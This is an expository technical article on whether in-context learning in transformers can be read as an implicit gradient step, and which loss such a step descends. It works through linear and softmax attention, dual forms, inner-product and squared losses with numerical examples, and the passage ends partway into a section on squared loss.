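# What loss the implicit gradient step of in-context learning descends

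## How linear attention can be rewritten as a gradient step

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. For example, a prompt might contain one film review followed by the word "positive", another followed by "negative", and a third with no label. The model will often supply the right label for the third. Each labelled review is a demonstration, which is an input-label pair, and the unlabelled review is the query.

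To train a machine learning model, a designer ordinarily picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse, and gradient descent moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers it. The parameters don't change while a model reads a prompt. But most language models are transformers, networks in which an operation called attention lets one part of a text influence another, and the arithmetic of attention closely resembles that of a small layer that has just taken one gradient step. For a simplified form called linear attention, the two are exactly the same. Whether this equivalence amounts to learning depends on which loss the step would lower.

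### Keys, values and linear attention

A transformer represents each input token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector $x$. Each layer has several attention heads. A head uses three matrices, fixed after training, to compute a query vector $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$ from a token's vector. It then takes the inner product $k_i^\top q$ of each token's key with the query vector. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head outputs the average of the values under those weights. "Query" therefore refers both to the unlabelled input and to the vector the head computes from it.

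Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each value by the raw inner product:

$$\mathrm{LinearAttn}(V,K,q)=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q .$$

The rewriting depends on the second equality, which only moves a bracket. Each $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of the value times the $b$-th entry of the key. The sum of these matrices does not involve the query $q$. The head multiplies $q$ by this sum, as a linear layer would, with weights that come from the prompt.

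Linear attention originally appealed to researchers because it was fast. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) used the regrouping to keep one running matrix instead of a growing list of keys and values, and reported predictions up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Its version also applies a feature function to keys and queries and keeps a normalising denominator; the derivations below omit both. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linearised attention is formally equivalent to the "fast weight" networks of the early 1990s, in which one network changes the weights of another by adding outer products to them.

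### From a gradient step to attention

Take a linear layer $F(x) = Wx$ with starting weights $W_0$, training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that depends on the layer's outputs $\hat y_i = W x_i$. The weight in row $a$, column $b$ affects only the $a$-th entry of each output, and does so at a rate equal to the $b$-th entry of the input. By the chain rule, the gradient is therefore a sum of outer products:

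$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=\sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat y_i}\,x_i^\top .$$

Gradient descent subtracts this, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$, from the weights. It is convenient to fold the minus sign and the learning rate into one vector per training example, the error signal $e_i = -\eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\hat y_i$, with the derivative taken at $W_0$. The change in the weights is then $\Delta W=\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, and the output on a new input $x$ after the step is

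$$F(x)=(W_0+\Delta W)\,x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x)=W_0x+\mathrm{LinearAttn}(E,X,x).$$

Here $E$ contains the error signals and $X$ contains the training inputs. The training inputs act as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query.

A small example with a single output shows that a gradient step and linear attention give the same prediction. Let $W_0=(1,0)$, with training inputs $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(1,1)$ and targets 3 and 0. The starting weights predict 1 for both inputs. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, the error signals are half the gaps between target and prediction, so $e_1=1$ and $e_2=-0.5$. The weight change is $1\cdot(1,0)-0.5\cdot(1,1)=(0.5,-0.5)$, and the new weights $(1.5,-0.5)$ give 2.5 on the test input $(2,1)$. Linear attention gives the same result without computing the new weights. The starting weights give 2 on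 the test input. Its inner products with the training inputs are 2 and 3, and weighting the error signals by these adds $1\cdot 2-0.5\cdot 3=0.5$.

This identity goes back to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), who proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* that the perceptron, an early trainable classifier, is an instance of a method that classifies a new input by its similarity to earlier ones. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restated the result for weight matrices in terms of keys and values, and said explicitly that none of the mathematics was new. Their version covers an entire training run, with each error signal computed from the weights at that point in training. To find out which training images a digit classifier draws on, they trained one for 3,000 updates of 128 images each,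 which gives 384,000 key-value pairs per layer. When the classifier's answer was correct, the class whose training images received the most total attention in the last layer matched that answer about 85% of the time.

Two of their side remarks also apply to prompts. First, a test input orthogonal to every training input gets the output $W_0x$, the same as before training. Second, the decomposition into keys and values is not unique. In the example above, a single training input $(1,-1)$ with error signal 0.5 also produces the weight change $(0.5,-0.5)$. The matrix alone is therefore not enough to recover the examples that produced it, let alone their labels.

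### From attention to a gradient step

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, ran the identity backwards. They started from an attention head in a pretrained GPT model and looked for a training step inside it. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the demonstration tokens and $X$ those of the query's own tokens. The full head computes

$$W_V[X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

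where $\sqrt d$ is a scaling factor. Dai and colleagues removed the softmax and the scaling factor, which leaves a sum over tokens, and split that sum in two:

$$\begin{aligned}
W_V[X';X]\,(W_K[X';X])^\top q
&=W_VX(W_KX)^\top q+W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q\\
&=W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q+\sum_i v_i k_i^\top q\\
&=(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q .
\end{aligned}$$

In the second line, $v_i$ and $k_i$ are the value and key of the $i$-th demonstration token. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}=W_VX(W_KX)^\top$ involves only the query's tokens and takes the place of $W_0$. Its subscript stands for zero-shot learning, the setting without demonstrations. The demonstrations contribute $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}=\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, which has the form of the weight change in the forward derivation. The values take the place of the error signals, so Dai and colleagues called them "meta-gradients". The name is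 slightly loose, because an error signal is a gradient multiplied by minus the learning rate. On their account, the pretrained model acts as an optimiser that produces meta-gradients from the demonstrations during the forward pass and applies them through attention.

The model's weights don't change. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) calls updates of this kind "implicit". The ordinary forward pass gives the same output as a computation with altered weights and no prompt context, but the hardware never performs that second computation. In the same sense, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is a matrix of implicit weights, and $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is the implicit update.

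Dai and colleagues compared this with explicit finetuning, where back-propagation computes real gradients from a training objective, and found the two similar on several measures across six classification tasks. The algebra would be the same for a model with random weights or a prompt with no labels.

The correspondence is also inexact. In the forward direction, one training example yields one key and one error signal. In a prompt, a demonstration such as a labelled review spans many tokens, each with its own key and value, and the label usually occupies different tokens from the input. In deeper layers, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is also not quite the zero-shot matrix, because earlier layers have already mixed information from the demonstrations into the query's tokens. *Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024), which averages such updates over separate one-example prompts, treats the discrepancy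 as minor and uses an approximation sign.

Dropping the softmax is the larger liberty. Work on prefix tuning, a method that adapts a model by prepending trainable keys and values, shows what happens when the softmax stays. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derives the result: the prepended vectors change the head's output by interpolation,

$$h\;\leftarrow\;(1-\lambda)\,h+\lambda\,\Delta h ,$$

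where $h$ is the output without them, $\Delta h$ is the output of attention to them alone, and $\lambda$ is the share of attention weight that they receive. Demonstrations enter the softmax in the same way. If they take 60% of the weight, the head keeps only 40% of what it would have computed from the query's tokens, whereas in linear attention that part survives whole and the demonstrations add to it. The share is itself a function of the query vector, as the formula in *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024) makes plain, so in general no single matrix $\Delta W$ can stand in for the demonstrations across all queries.

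Theorists use linear attention despite this drawback mainly because it is tractable. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives this reason and also reports that a single linear head matches or beats two-head softmax attention on linear regression, and that linear models reproduce several features of how full transformers train. These findings are decent support for using linear attention to study regression, but weaker support for conclusions about language models, where the basic linear transformer largely lags behind the softmax version (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). Dai and colleagues listed the relaxation to linear attention among their limitations and acknowledged that standard attention may work in a more complicated way.

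### What each direction takes as given

Even for linear attention, where the algebra is exact, the two derivations start from different things.

| | Forwards: gradient step to attention | Backwards: attention to gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | $W_0$, the layer's weights before the step | $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, a product of the query's own values and keys |
| Keys | The training inputs $x_i$ | $k_i=W_Kx'_i$, one per demonstration token |
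| Loss | Someone chooses it before the step | None |
| Learning rate | Someone chooses it | None; any value would fit |
| Values | $e_i=-\eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\hat y_i$, which follows from the loss | $v_i=W_Vx'_i$, which follows from the trained matrix $W_V$ |
| Query | The new input $x$ | $q=W_Qx$ |

Deriving linear attention from a gradient step starts with a loss and differentiates it to get the error signals. The reverse derivation starts with the attention values and treats them as the error signals, without ever specifying a loss.

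For linear regression with squared loss, *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) writes the error signals in the gradient step as $e_i=\eta\,(y_i-W_0x_i)$, the learning rate times the target minus the current prediction. Every error signal depends on the starting weights $W_0$, but the expression for the values, $v_i=W_Vx'_i$, has no explicit term for starting weights. In a GPT-style model, each token's vector depends only on the tokens up to and including it, and the demonstrations precede the query. When the query changes, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ changes but the demonstrations' values stay the same, so the values cannot track how the errors $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ makes on the demonstrations vary with the query. They might still encode errors relative to a fixed starting point, if training has arranged $W_V$ and the earlier layers to do so.

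The numerical example can also be worked in reverse, starting from the attention head. Suppose a linear attention head has keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, values 1 and −0.5, and $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}=(1,0)$. On the query vector $(2,1)$ it outputs 2.5, just as the trained layer did. This output is consistent with a step on squared error towards the targets 3 and 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. It is equally consistent with targets of 2 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, since those choices give the same two error signals. The values could also be numbers that $W_V$ happens to produce, with no targets involved.

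In *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, Ren and Liu (2023) called the comparison with gradient descent "more of a formal resemblance" because it left both the loss and the training data unspecified. They proposed a loss built from the inner product of values and predictions. Their loss is one candidate, but the identity alone does not establish which loss, if any, has the values as its error signals, or whether a loss that fits the step has anything to do with getting the demonstrations' labels right.

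## When an update counts as descending a loss

One line of algebra gives a loss whose gradient step reproduces linear attention. The same algebra works for any rule that adds something to the weights, so the existence of such a loss is not evidence that a model learns from its prompt. A single step is also consistent with infinitely many losses, which can have different minimisers or none.

### Every update descends some loss

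Suppose some process adds a matrix $G$ to the weights $W_0$ of a linear layer. Define the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}(G^\top W).$$

The trace is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices, so the loss is linear in $W$. Its gradient is therefore $-G/\eta$ everywhere, and one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds exactly $G$ to $W$. This holds for any $G$, even a matrix of random numbers.

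For linear attention, $G=\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ and the loss becomes $-\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i v_i^\top Wk_i$. Apart from the factor $1/\eta$, this is the inner-product loss, which is minus the inner product of each value with the prediction $Wk_i$. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) derives the linear attention update from this loss, one token at a time. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives a general recipe for constructing a loss from the coefficients of a memory update. For linear attention, the recipe's two quadratic terms cancel, leaving only the linear term.

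Dherin and colleagues proved a related result for transformer blocks with any kind of attention, including softmax. Their weights are in a different place from those of Dai and colleagues, whose $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ belongs to the attention head itself. In a transformer block, the output of attention goes into a small feedforward network, and the $W$ of Dherin and colleagues is the first weight matrix of that network. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output at the query token $x$ when there is no context, and $A(C,x)$ the output when the context $C$ is present. They looked for a change in $W$ that makes up for deleting the context, so that $(W+\Delta W)A(x)=WA(C,x)$. The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

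$$\Delta W=\frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If $W=(3,1)$, $A(x)=(1,0)$ and $A(C,x)=(1,2)$, the context raises the layer's output from 3 to 5, and the formula gives the update $(2,0)$. An update of $(2,2)$ or $(2,-7)$ would also work, because the second entry of $A(x)$ is zero. Choosing the smallest matrix is a natural convention.

Adding the context tokens $c_1,c_2,\dots$ one at a time then gives a sequence of weights $W_1,W_2,\dots$, each of which makes up for one more token. Proposition 2.6 of Dherin and colleagues writes this sequence as gradient descent:

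$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta_i^\top W),\qquad h=\frac{1}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2},$$

$$\Delta_i=W_0\,(a_i-a_{i+1})\,a_0^\top .$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention output at the query token when the context consists of its first $i$ tokens, so $a_0=A(x)$. The matrix $\Delta_i$ measures how much token $c_{i+1}$ changes the attention output. Each token defines a new loss, which is used for only one step. The losses also depend on the query through the attention outputs $a_i$, so the same prompt produces a different sequence of losses for each query. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the construction to every token position and every block, and each position gets its own update. With linear attention, the dependence on the query is milder because the update contains the matrix $\sum_i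 v_ik_i^\top$, which is the same for all queries, and the query enters only through a factor that multiplies it.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form establishes little. In Remark 2.7 they call it "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates" and note that any sequence $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ can be written in the same form. They think the proposition's content lies in the structure of $\Delta_i$. They add that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. For a task-level loss, they use a special case in which suitably chosen linear attention weights reproduce a least-squares step on the labels.

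### One step fits many losses

A gradient step depends only on the slope of the loss at the starting weights. Any loss with gradient $-G/\eta$ at $W_0$ produces the same step, whatever its shape elsewhere. Squared loss can always meet this condition. For half the squared error with targets $t_i$, the error signal is $\eta$ times the residual $t_i-W_0k_i$. Setting this equal to the value $v_i$ and solving for the target gives

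$$t_i=W_0k_i+\frac{v_i}{\eta}.$$

These targets exist for any values at all, including the values of a randomly initialised head.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proved the simplest case in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. They built sequence layers that update a small inner model by gradient steps as they read the input. If the inner model is linear, starts from $W_0=0$ and takes one step on the squared error between $Wk_i$ and $v_i$, with a learning rate that makes the targets equal to the values, the layer is exactly linear attention. As a check, they trained language models with 125 million parameters using each version of the layer, and both reached a perplexity of 15.23 (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token).

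Linear attention therefore takes a gradient step on squared error, but this is uninformative until someone identifies the targets $t_i$. In a prompt of labelled film reviews, for example, the targets may or may not be the labels "positive" and "negative" encoded as numbers. If they are, each attention value must equal the learning rate times the difference between the label and the starting weights' prediction for that review.

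Losses that give the same output after one gradient step can give very different outputs after more steps. For example, let the keys be $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(1,1)$, with values $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-1$, starting weights $W_0=0$, query vector $q=(1,2)$ and learning rate $\eta=0.5$. Linear attention outputs $1\cdot1-1\cdot3=-2$. One gradient step gives the same output for each of three losses: the inner-product loss with its factor $1/\eta$, squared loss with targets $1/0.5=2$ and $-1/0.5=-2$, and $\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert W-(W_0+G)\rVert^2$, the scaled squared distance to the weights that the update produces. The table gives the output on $q$ as gradient descent continues on each loss.

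| Steps taken | Inner-product loss | Squared loss, targets 2 and −2 | Distance to the updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −4 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | −3.25 | −2 |
| At the minimiser | No minimiser | −6 | −2 |

After one step the weights are $(0,-1)$ in every case, and they predict 0 for $k_1$ and −1 for $k_2$. The gradient of the inner-product loss does not depend on these predictions, so the second step adds $(0,-1)$ again and the output doubles. Under squared loss the residuals are now 2 and −1, so the second step adds $0.5\,[2\,(1,0)-1\,(1,1)]=(0.5,-0.5)$, which brings the weights to $(0.5,-1.5)$ and the output to −2.5. Further steps converge to the weights $(2,-4)$, which match both targets exactly and give −6 on the query. Descent on the inner-product loss also gives −6 at the third step, but its output then keeps decreasing without bound.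 *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026), which proposes a refinement of linear attention, describes the inner-product loss as an "unbounded correlation objective".

The update in the example is also consistent with a classification loss. Suppose the two demonstrations have labels 1 and 0, the layer turns its output into a probability with the logistic function, and the learning rate is 2. With zero weights, both demonstrations get a probability of one half, so the error signals of the logistic loss are $2\,(1-0.5)=1$ and $2\,(0-0.5)=-1$, which are again the values in the example. The keys, values and output alone therefore don't determine whether the step descends a regression loss, a classification loss or neither.

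The requirement is even looser for natural gradient descent, which multiplies the negative gradient by a symmetric positive definite matrix before taking the step. This amounts to measuring distances between weights differently. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved that any learning rule that improves a scalar measure of performance has this form for a suitable matrix, provided the steps are small enough. Their setting includes in-context learning. For a given loss, an update only has to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the negative gradient to qualify.

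This condition is easy to meet. If the labels in the example were 1 and −3, the negative gradient of half the squared error would be $(-2,-3)$, which does not point along the update $(0,-1)$. But the two vectors have a positive inner product, 3, so the update is a natural gradient step on the error for those labels too. Shoji and colleagues also derived how much distortion this requires, measured by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the best available matrix. The ratio is 1 when the update points straight along the negative gradient, and it grows without limit as the angle between them approaches 90 degrees. Here it is about 3.5. Unless such a ratio is given, describing an update as "natural gradient descent on the label error" means little more than that it lowers the label error.

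### Weights or query as the variable

These losses are all functions of the weights. Another line of work holds the weights and stored vectors fixed and describes attention as descent that moves the query vector. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, generalised the Hopfield network, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from an imperfect cue by lowering an energy. With stored patterns $x_i$ as the columns of $X$ and the query vector $\xi$ as the state, their energy is $E(\xi)=-\beta^{-1}\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i^\top\xi}+\tfrac12\xi^\top\xi$ plus a constant. The update that lowers it, $\xi\leftarrow X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$, is softmax attention with the patterns as both keys and values, and it uses no labels. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained attention layers to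 remove noise from a query vector, given clean, unlabelled examples from the same distribution. The trained layer took one gradient step on an energy of this type, and further steps could make the estimate worse. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, looked for an energy whose descent steps match the forward pass of a complete transformer, but only partly overcame the obstacles to finding one. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) instead designs layers around an energy, which forces the output and value matrices to reuse the query and key matrices. An energy over the query vector can exist whether or not the prompt's values encode errors on labels, so these results do not show which loss over the implicit weights, if any, in-context learning descends.

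### Tests for calling a loss the objective

Some loss always fits, so we need further grounds to call a particular loss the objective. Four tests are useful, listed roughly in order of strictness.

We should be able to write down the loss without first looking at the update. The linear loss built from $G$ fails this test, and so do the targets $W_0k_i+v_i/\eta$ when we choose them only because they reproduce the values. The distance to the updated weights is the most extreme failure, because any process would minimise this loss in one step. The inner-product loss does somewhat better because its formula is the same for every prompt, but it takes its values from the head, and the update writes those same values into the weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) passes the test by starting from the squared error on the labels and then constructing attention weights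 that reproduce the gradient step. Without such a loss, the values are only pseudo-gradients, meaning that they take the place of a gradient but nobody has derived them from a stated loss.

The loss should also have a minimiser, since otherwise no setting of the weights completes the task. In the numerical example, each further step on the inner-product loss lowers the loss by another 2 and pushes the output further from zero, however large it already is. This requirement shouldn't be applied too strictly, because logistic loss also has no minimiser when a linear layer can separate the two classes perfectly. But logistic loss can't fall below zero, whereas the inner-product loss has no lower bound. A loss can also have a minimiser that isn't the goal. In the linear version of the denoising problem that Smart and colleagues studied, one step on the energy gives a good estimate of the clean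 vector, while repeated steps would shrink the estimate towards zero.

An update counts as learning from the demonstrations only if the loss it descends compares predictions with labels. A label-fitting loss does this and is smallest when the two agree. Containing the labels is not enough. If the values were the labels themselves, the inner-product loss would contain every label, but for a label of 1 it would be lower at a prediction of 100 than at a prediction of 1. For the update to descend the squared error on the labels, raising a label by 1 should raise the corresponding value by $\eta$, and raising the starting weights' prediction for that demonstration by 1 should lower the value by $\eta$. Values that change with the labels but not with the predictions are consistent with storing the labels in memory, which can be useful without correcting any error.

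The most demanding test is whether the loss also predicts later updates. This test can distinguish losses that agree on the first step, as the table shows, but it requires a model that makes more than one update, such as a stack of layers or a layer that revises its weights as it processes the input. It can also show that no fixed loss fits, because repeated updates that depend on the current weights follow the gradient of a fixed loss only if they satisfy a symmetry condition.

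Repeating the demonstrations in the prompt doesn't work as this test for a single linear attention layer. If the repeated tokens produce the same keys and values, the sum doubles and the output in the example becomes −4. Two steps on the inner-product loss give the same output, but so does one step on squared loss with all four demonstrations in a single batch, because a batch step computes every residual at $W_0$. An output of −2.5 would require recomputing the residuals between the first and second copies of the demonstrations.

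Sun and colleagues measured how much such recomputation helps language models. Dividing sequences of 2,048 tokens into batches of 16, so that each batch used weights already updated on the earlier ones, lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. This was the largest single improvement among the changes they tested, though their layer by then also included normalisation and a residual connection, so it was no longer plain linear attention. Taking many steps instead of one can therefore matter a good deal in practice, even when the inner loss stays the same.

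### Whether functional equivalence is enough

A weaker standard would say that a prompt acts as a gradient step whenever the output equals that of a model that has taken one. Dherin and colleagues defend a similar position. They compare their approach to studying discrete optimisation through continuous dynamical systems, which doesn't assume that the computer runs the continuous version.

The approach has practical uses that don't depend on any particular loss. Because their exact update changes with the query, Dherin and colleagues used least squares to fit one fixed update to up to 100 queries. As they fitted more queries, the patched model without the context came closer to the original model with the context on new queries. A fixed update could eventually avoid the need to reprocess a long prompt. They also compared attention with a recurrent layer of similar size. The successive updates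 shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but remained unstable with the recurrent layer, which they suggested could explain why recurrent networks are weaker at in-context learning.

Their other experiments differ in how much they can show about learning. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the ordinary and patched forward passes agreed to about one part in a million. This confirms that an already proven identity is numerically stable, but even perfect agreement would not be evidence about the objective. They also ran a comparison whose result the identity did not guarantee, in which they finetuned the feedforward weights of a pretrained transformer by stochastic gradient descent on the same examples that another copy of the model read in its prompt. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the finetuning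 gradients.

This is evidence that the prompt has an effect relevant to the task, at least for models trained on regression, but it is weaker evidence of gradient descent. Any sufficiently small update that lowers a loss has a positive inner product with the negative gradient of that loss, so two methods that improve the same predictions are likely to show some alignment whatever their mechanisms. The degree of alignment therefore matters more than its presence, and the most useful baseline would be another method that improves the predictions, since random updates are too easy to beat.

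The objection to the weaker standard is that it counts too many things as descending a loss. One critic of Dai and colleagues compared calling attention layers "meta-gradient updates" to calling a rock in a pipe a utility optimiser. The rock reduces the flow of water, and one can write down a function that it appears to minimise, but this description predicts nothing new. If water starts flowing around the rock, the rock does not move to block it, as something really minimising the flow would. The gradient form of attention has the same weakness, since it fits an untrained network just as well.

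Despite this objection, functional equivalence is still a sound basis for replacing a prompt with a change in weights, or for comparing how different architectures absorb context. But it doesn't show that a model fits the labels in its prompt, because the equivalence would hold just as exactly for a model that ignored them. Showing this requires observations that would differ between the two models, such as how the values change when someone alters a label or the model's current prediction.

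## Values read as targets: inner-product loss, squared loss and the delta rule

Ren and Liu gave the most explicit general account of which loss attention descends. They proved that the output of a softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a small model after one gradient step on the inner-product loss, with the value vectors as training labels. Many later papers on sequence layers also treat the values as targets, but use squared loss, whose gradient contains a residual. Under either loss, the values are the task's labels, such as "positive" and "negative", only if another part of the network has put those labels there.

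### A softmax layer as one step on the inner-product loss

Dai and colleagues removed the softmax before rewriting attention as a gradient step. Ren and Liu kept it by writing the exponential of an inner product as an inner product of transformed vectors, $\exp(k^\top q)=\phi(k)^\top\phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a feature map and the key and query vectors have already absorbed the scaling factor. An exact map needs infinitely many features, so in their experiments they approximated it with 1,200 random ones.

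They then defined a "dual model", $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, and gave it one training example per demonstration token $x_i$. The input is the token's key, $k_i=W_Kx_i$, and the label is its value, $v_i=W_Vx_i$. The test input is the query vector $q$. The loss in their Theorem 3.1 is

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^\top W\phi(k_i).$$

Its gradient is the same at every $W$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

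$$\widehat W=W_0+\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top,\qquad W_0=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} v'_j\,\phi(k'_j)^\top,$$

where $v'_j$ and $k'_j$ are the values and keys of the query's own tokens. Multiplying $\widehat W$ by $\phi(q)$ turns every feature product back into an exponentiated score, and the result is exactly the output of softmax attention.

The number $D$ is the softmax denominator, the sum of the exponentiated scores over the demonstration tokens and the query's own tokens. Ren and Liu call it a constant. It is constant for any one query but changes with the query vector, so each query's loss has its own scale. A more awkward problem is that $D$ also appears in $W_0$, so the starting weights depend on the demonstrations, although they are meant to describe the model before it learns from them.

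For example, suppose the query has one token of its own, with exponentiated score 2 and value 1, and the prompt has two demonstration tokens with exponentiated scores 2 and 1 and values 4 and −2. Without the demonstrations, the layer outputs 1. With them, $D=5$, the starting weights predict $2/5=0.4$, and the gradient step adds $(2\cdot4-1\cdot2)/5=1.2$, for an output of 1.6. The demonstrations also cause the fall from 1 to 0.4 by taking 60% of the attention weight, which is the same interpolation that appears in prefix tuning. This fall happens outside the gradient step, so although the theorem is exact, its gradient step accounts for only part of the demonstrations' effect.

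Ren and Liu checked the equivalence numerically on a layer trained on linear regression, with 15 demonstrations in the prompt. After 15 epochs of training, the dual model's prediction matched the layer's output. This is expected if each epoch used one demonstration, because the gradient doesn't depend on the current weights, so 15 separate steps add up to one batch step. They note that a randomly initialised layer would pass the same check.

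The theorem extends to deeper networks. In a stack of attention layers, each layer has its own dual model and its own loss, with labels computed from the previous layer's output. Adding a feedforward network changes the labels to $W_FW_Vx_i$, where $W_F$ depends on which feedforward units are active at the query token. The attention output determines which units are active, so these labels can't be computed until the layer has produced the output that the training step is supposed to explain.

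### Why Ren and Liu call it representation learning

The "label" $W_Vx_i$ in the theorem is a projection of a whole token vector. In a prompt of film reviews, every token, even a comma, is a separate training example with its own label. In Ren and Liu's regression experiments, each token joins an input and its answer in one vector, so the key and the value can both contain the answer. The loss never compares an answer predicted from the input alone with the correct answer.

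Ren and Liu therefore describe the step as representation learning and compare it with contrastive learning without negative samples. That method trains a network to predict the representation of one altered version of an image from another, without human labels. In attention, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce two versions of each token, and the step on $W$ brings the transformed key closer to the value. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose. Contrastive methods train the networks that produce the representations, whereas $W_K$ and $W_V$ stay fixed while the model reads the prompt.

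They also proved a generalisation bound, which shows that when $N$ is large, weights fitted to $N$ demonstration tokens have nearly as low an inner-product loss on new tokens from the same task as on those $N$. The bound doesn't directly cover errors on task labels. It also assumes a cap on the norm of $W$, since without one the loss has no minimum.

### Adding a minimum without a residual

Ren and Liu recognised the missing minimum as a flaw. They describe the inner product as a cosine similarity, but a true cosine divides by the lengths of both vectors and so can't exceed one. Without this division, the loss can fall to minus infinity as the weights grow. As a repair, they proposed adding a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2\eta}\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights. A gradient step then gives

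$$W_1=(1-\alpha)\,W_0+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=\frac1D\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top,$$

so a positive $\alpha$ reduces the contribution of the query's own tokens.

Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero gives its minimiser, $W=\Delta W/\alpha$, which is the original update scaled by $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha=1$, the penalised loss is, apart from constants, the squared distance between $W$ and $\Delta W$, and such a loss can be written for any additive update. The predictions at the minimiser need not resemble the values, because the gradient still contains no residual.

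In the linear-regression test, the penalty (positive $\alpha$) made the layer converge to a poorer result than the unmodified layer. With negative $\alpha$, which rewards large weights and makes the loss fall even faster, the layer converged sooner than the unmodified one and to about as good a result. Ren and Liu suggested that a suitable $\alpha$ preserves information by giving the attention matrix full rank, an explanation that doesn't involve the inner loss.

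The test is weak evidence about in-context learning because each experiment used only one regression task. A single attention layer failed to learn when the task varied between training steps, so Ren and Liu kept the task fixed. The layer could then store the solution in its trained parameters instead of inferring it from the prompt.

They also finetuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on four tasks from the GLUE benchmark, using six nonzero settings of $\alpha$. On CoLA, which tests grammaticality judgements, the score rose from 56.82 to 61.42 with $\alpha=-0.5$ and to 58.34 with $\alpha=0.1$, but fell to 27.01 with $\alpha=0.5$. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, every setting scored lower than the unmodified model. Neither sign of $\alpha$ was consistently better.

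These results make sense if the loss's lack of a minimum does little harm in practice. A single step on an unbounded loss is still finite, so divergence is not a problem for a layer that takes only one. The results also suggest that a loss can describe a useful layer even if it is a poor objective, which experiments with gradient ascent test more directly.

Contrastive learning often uses negative samples, examples whose representations the model should push apart. Ren and Liu added them by subtracting from each token's value a fraction of the average value of other tokens, chosen because they received little attention. At the best setting, training became slightly faster on linear regression, but it became worse on a trigonometric task. On GLUE, the best setting helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. The modified value differs from a residual, which would subtract the model's current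 prediction for that token.

Another of their suggestions does include a residual. It replaces the inner product with squared error, while keeping the penalty on the weights.

### Squared loss and test-time regression

Expanding the squared loss for one key-value pair shows how it is related to the inner-product loss:

$$\tfrac12\lVert v-Wk\rVert^2=-\,v^\top Wk+\tfrac12\lVert Wk\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

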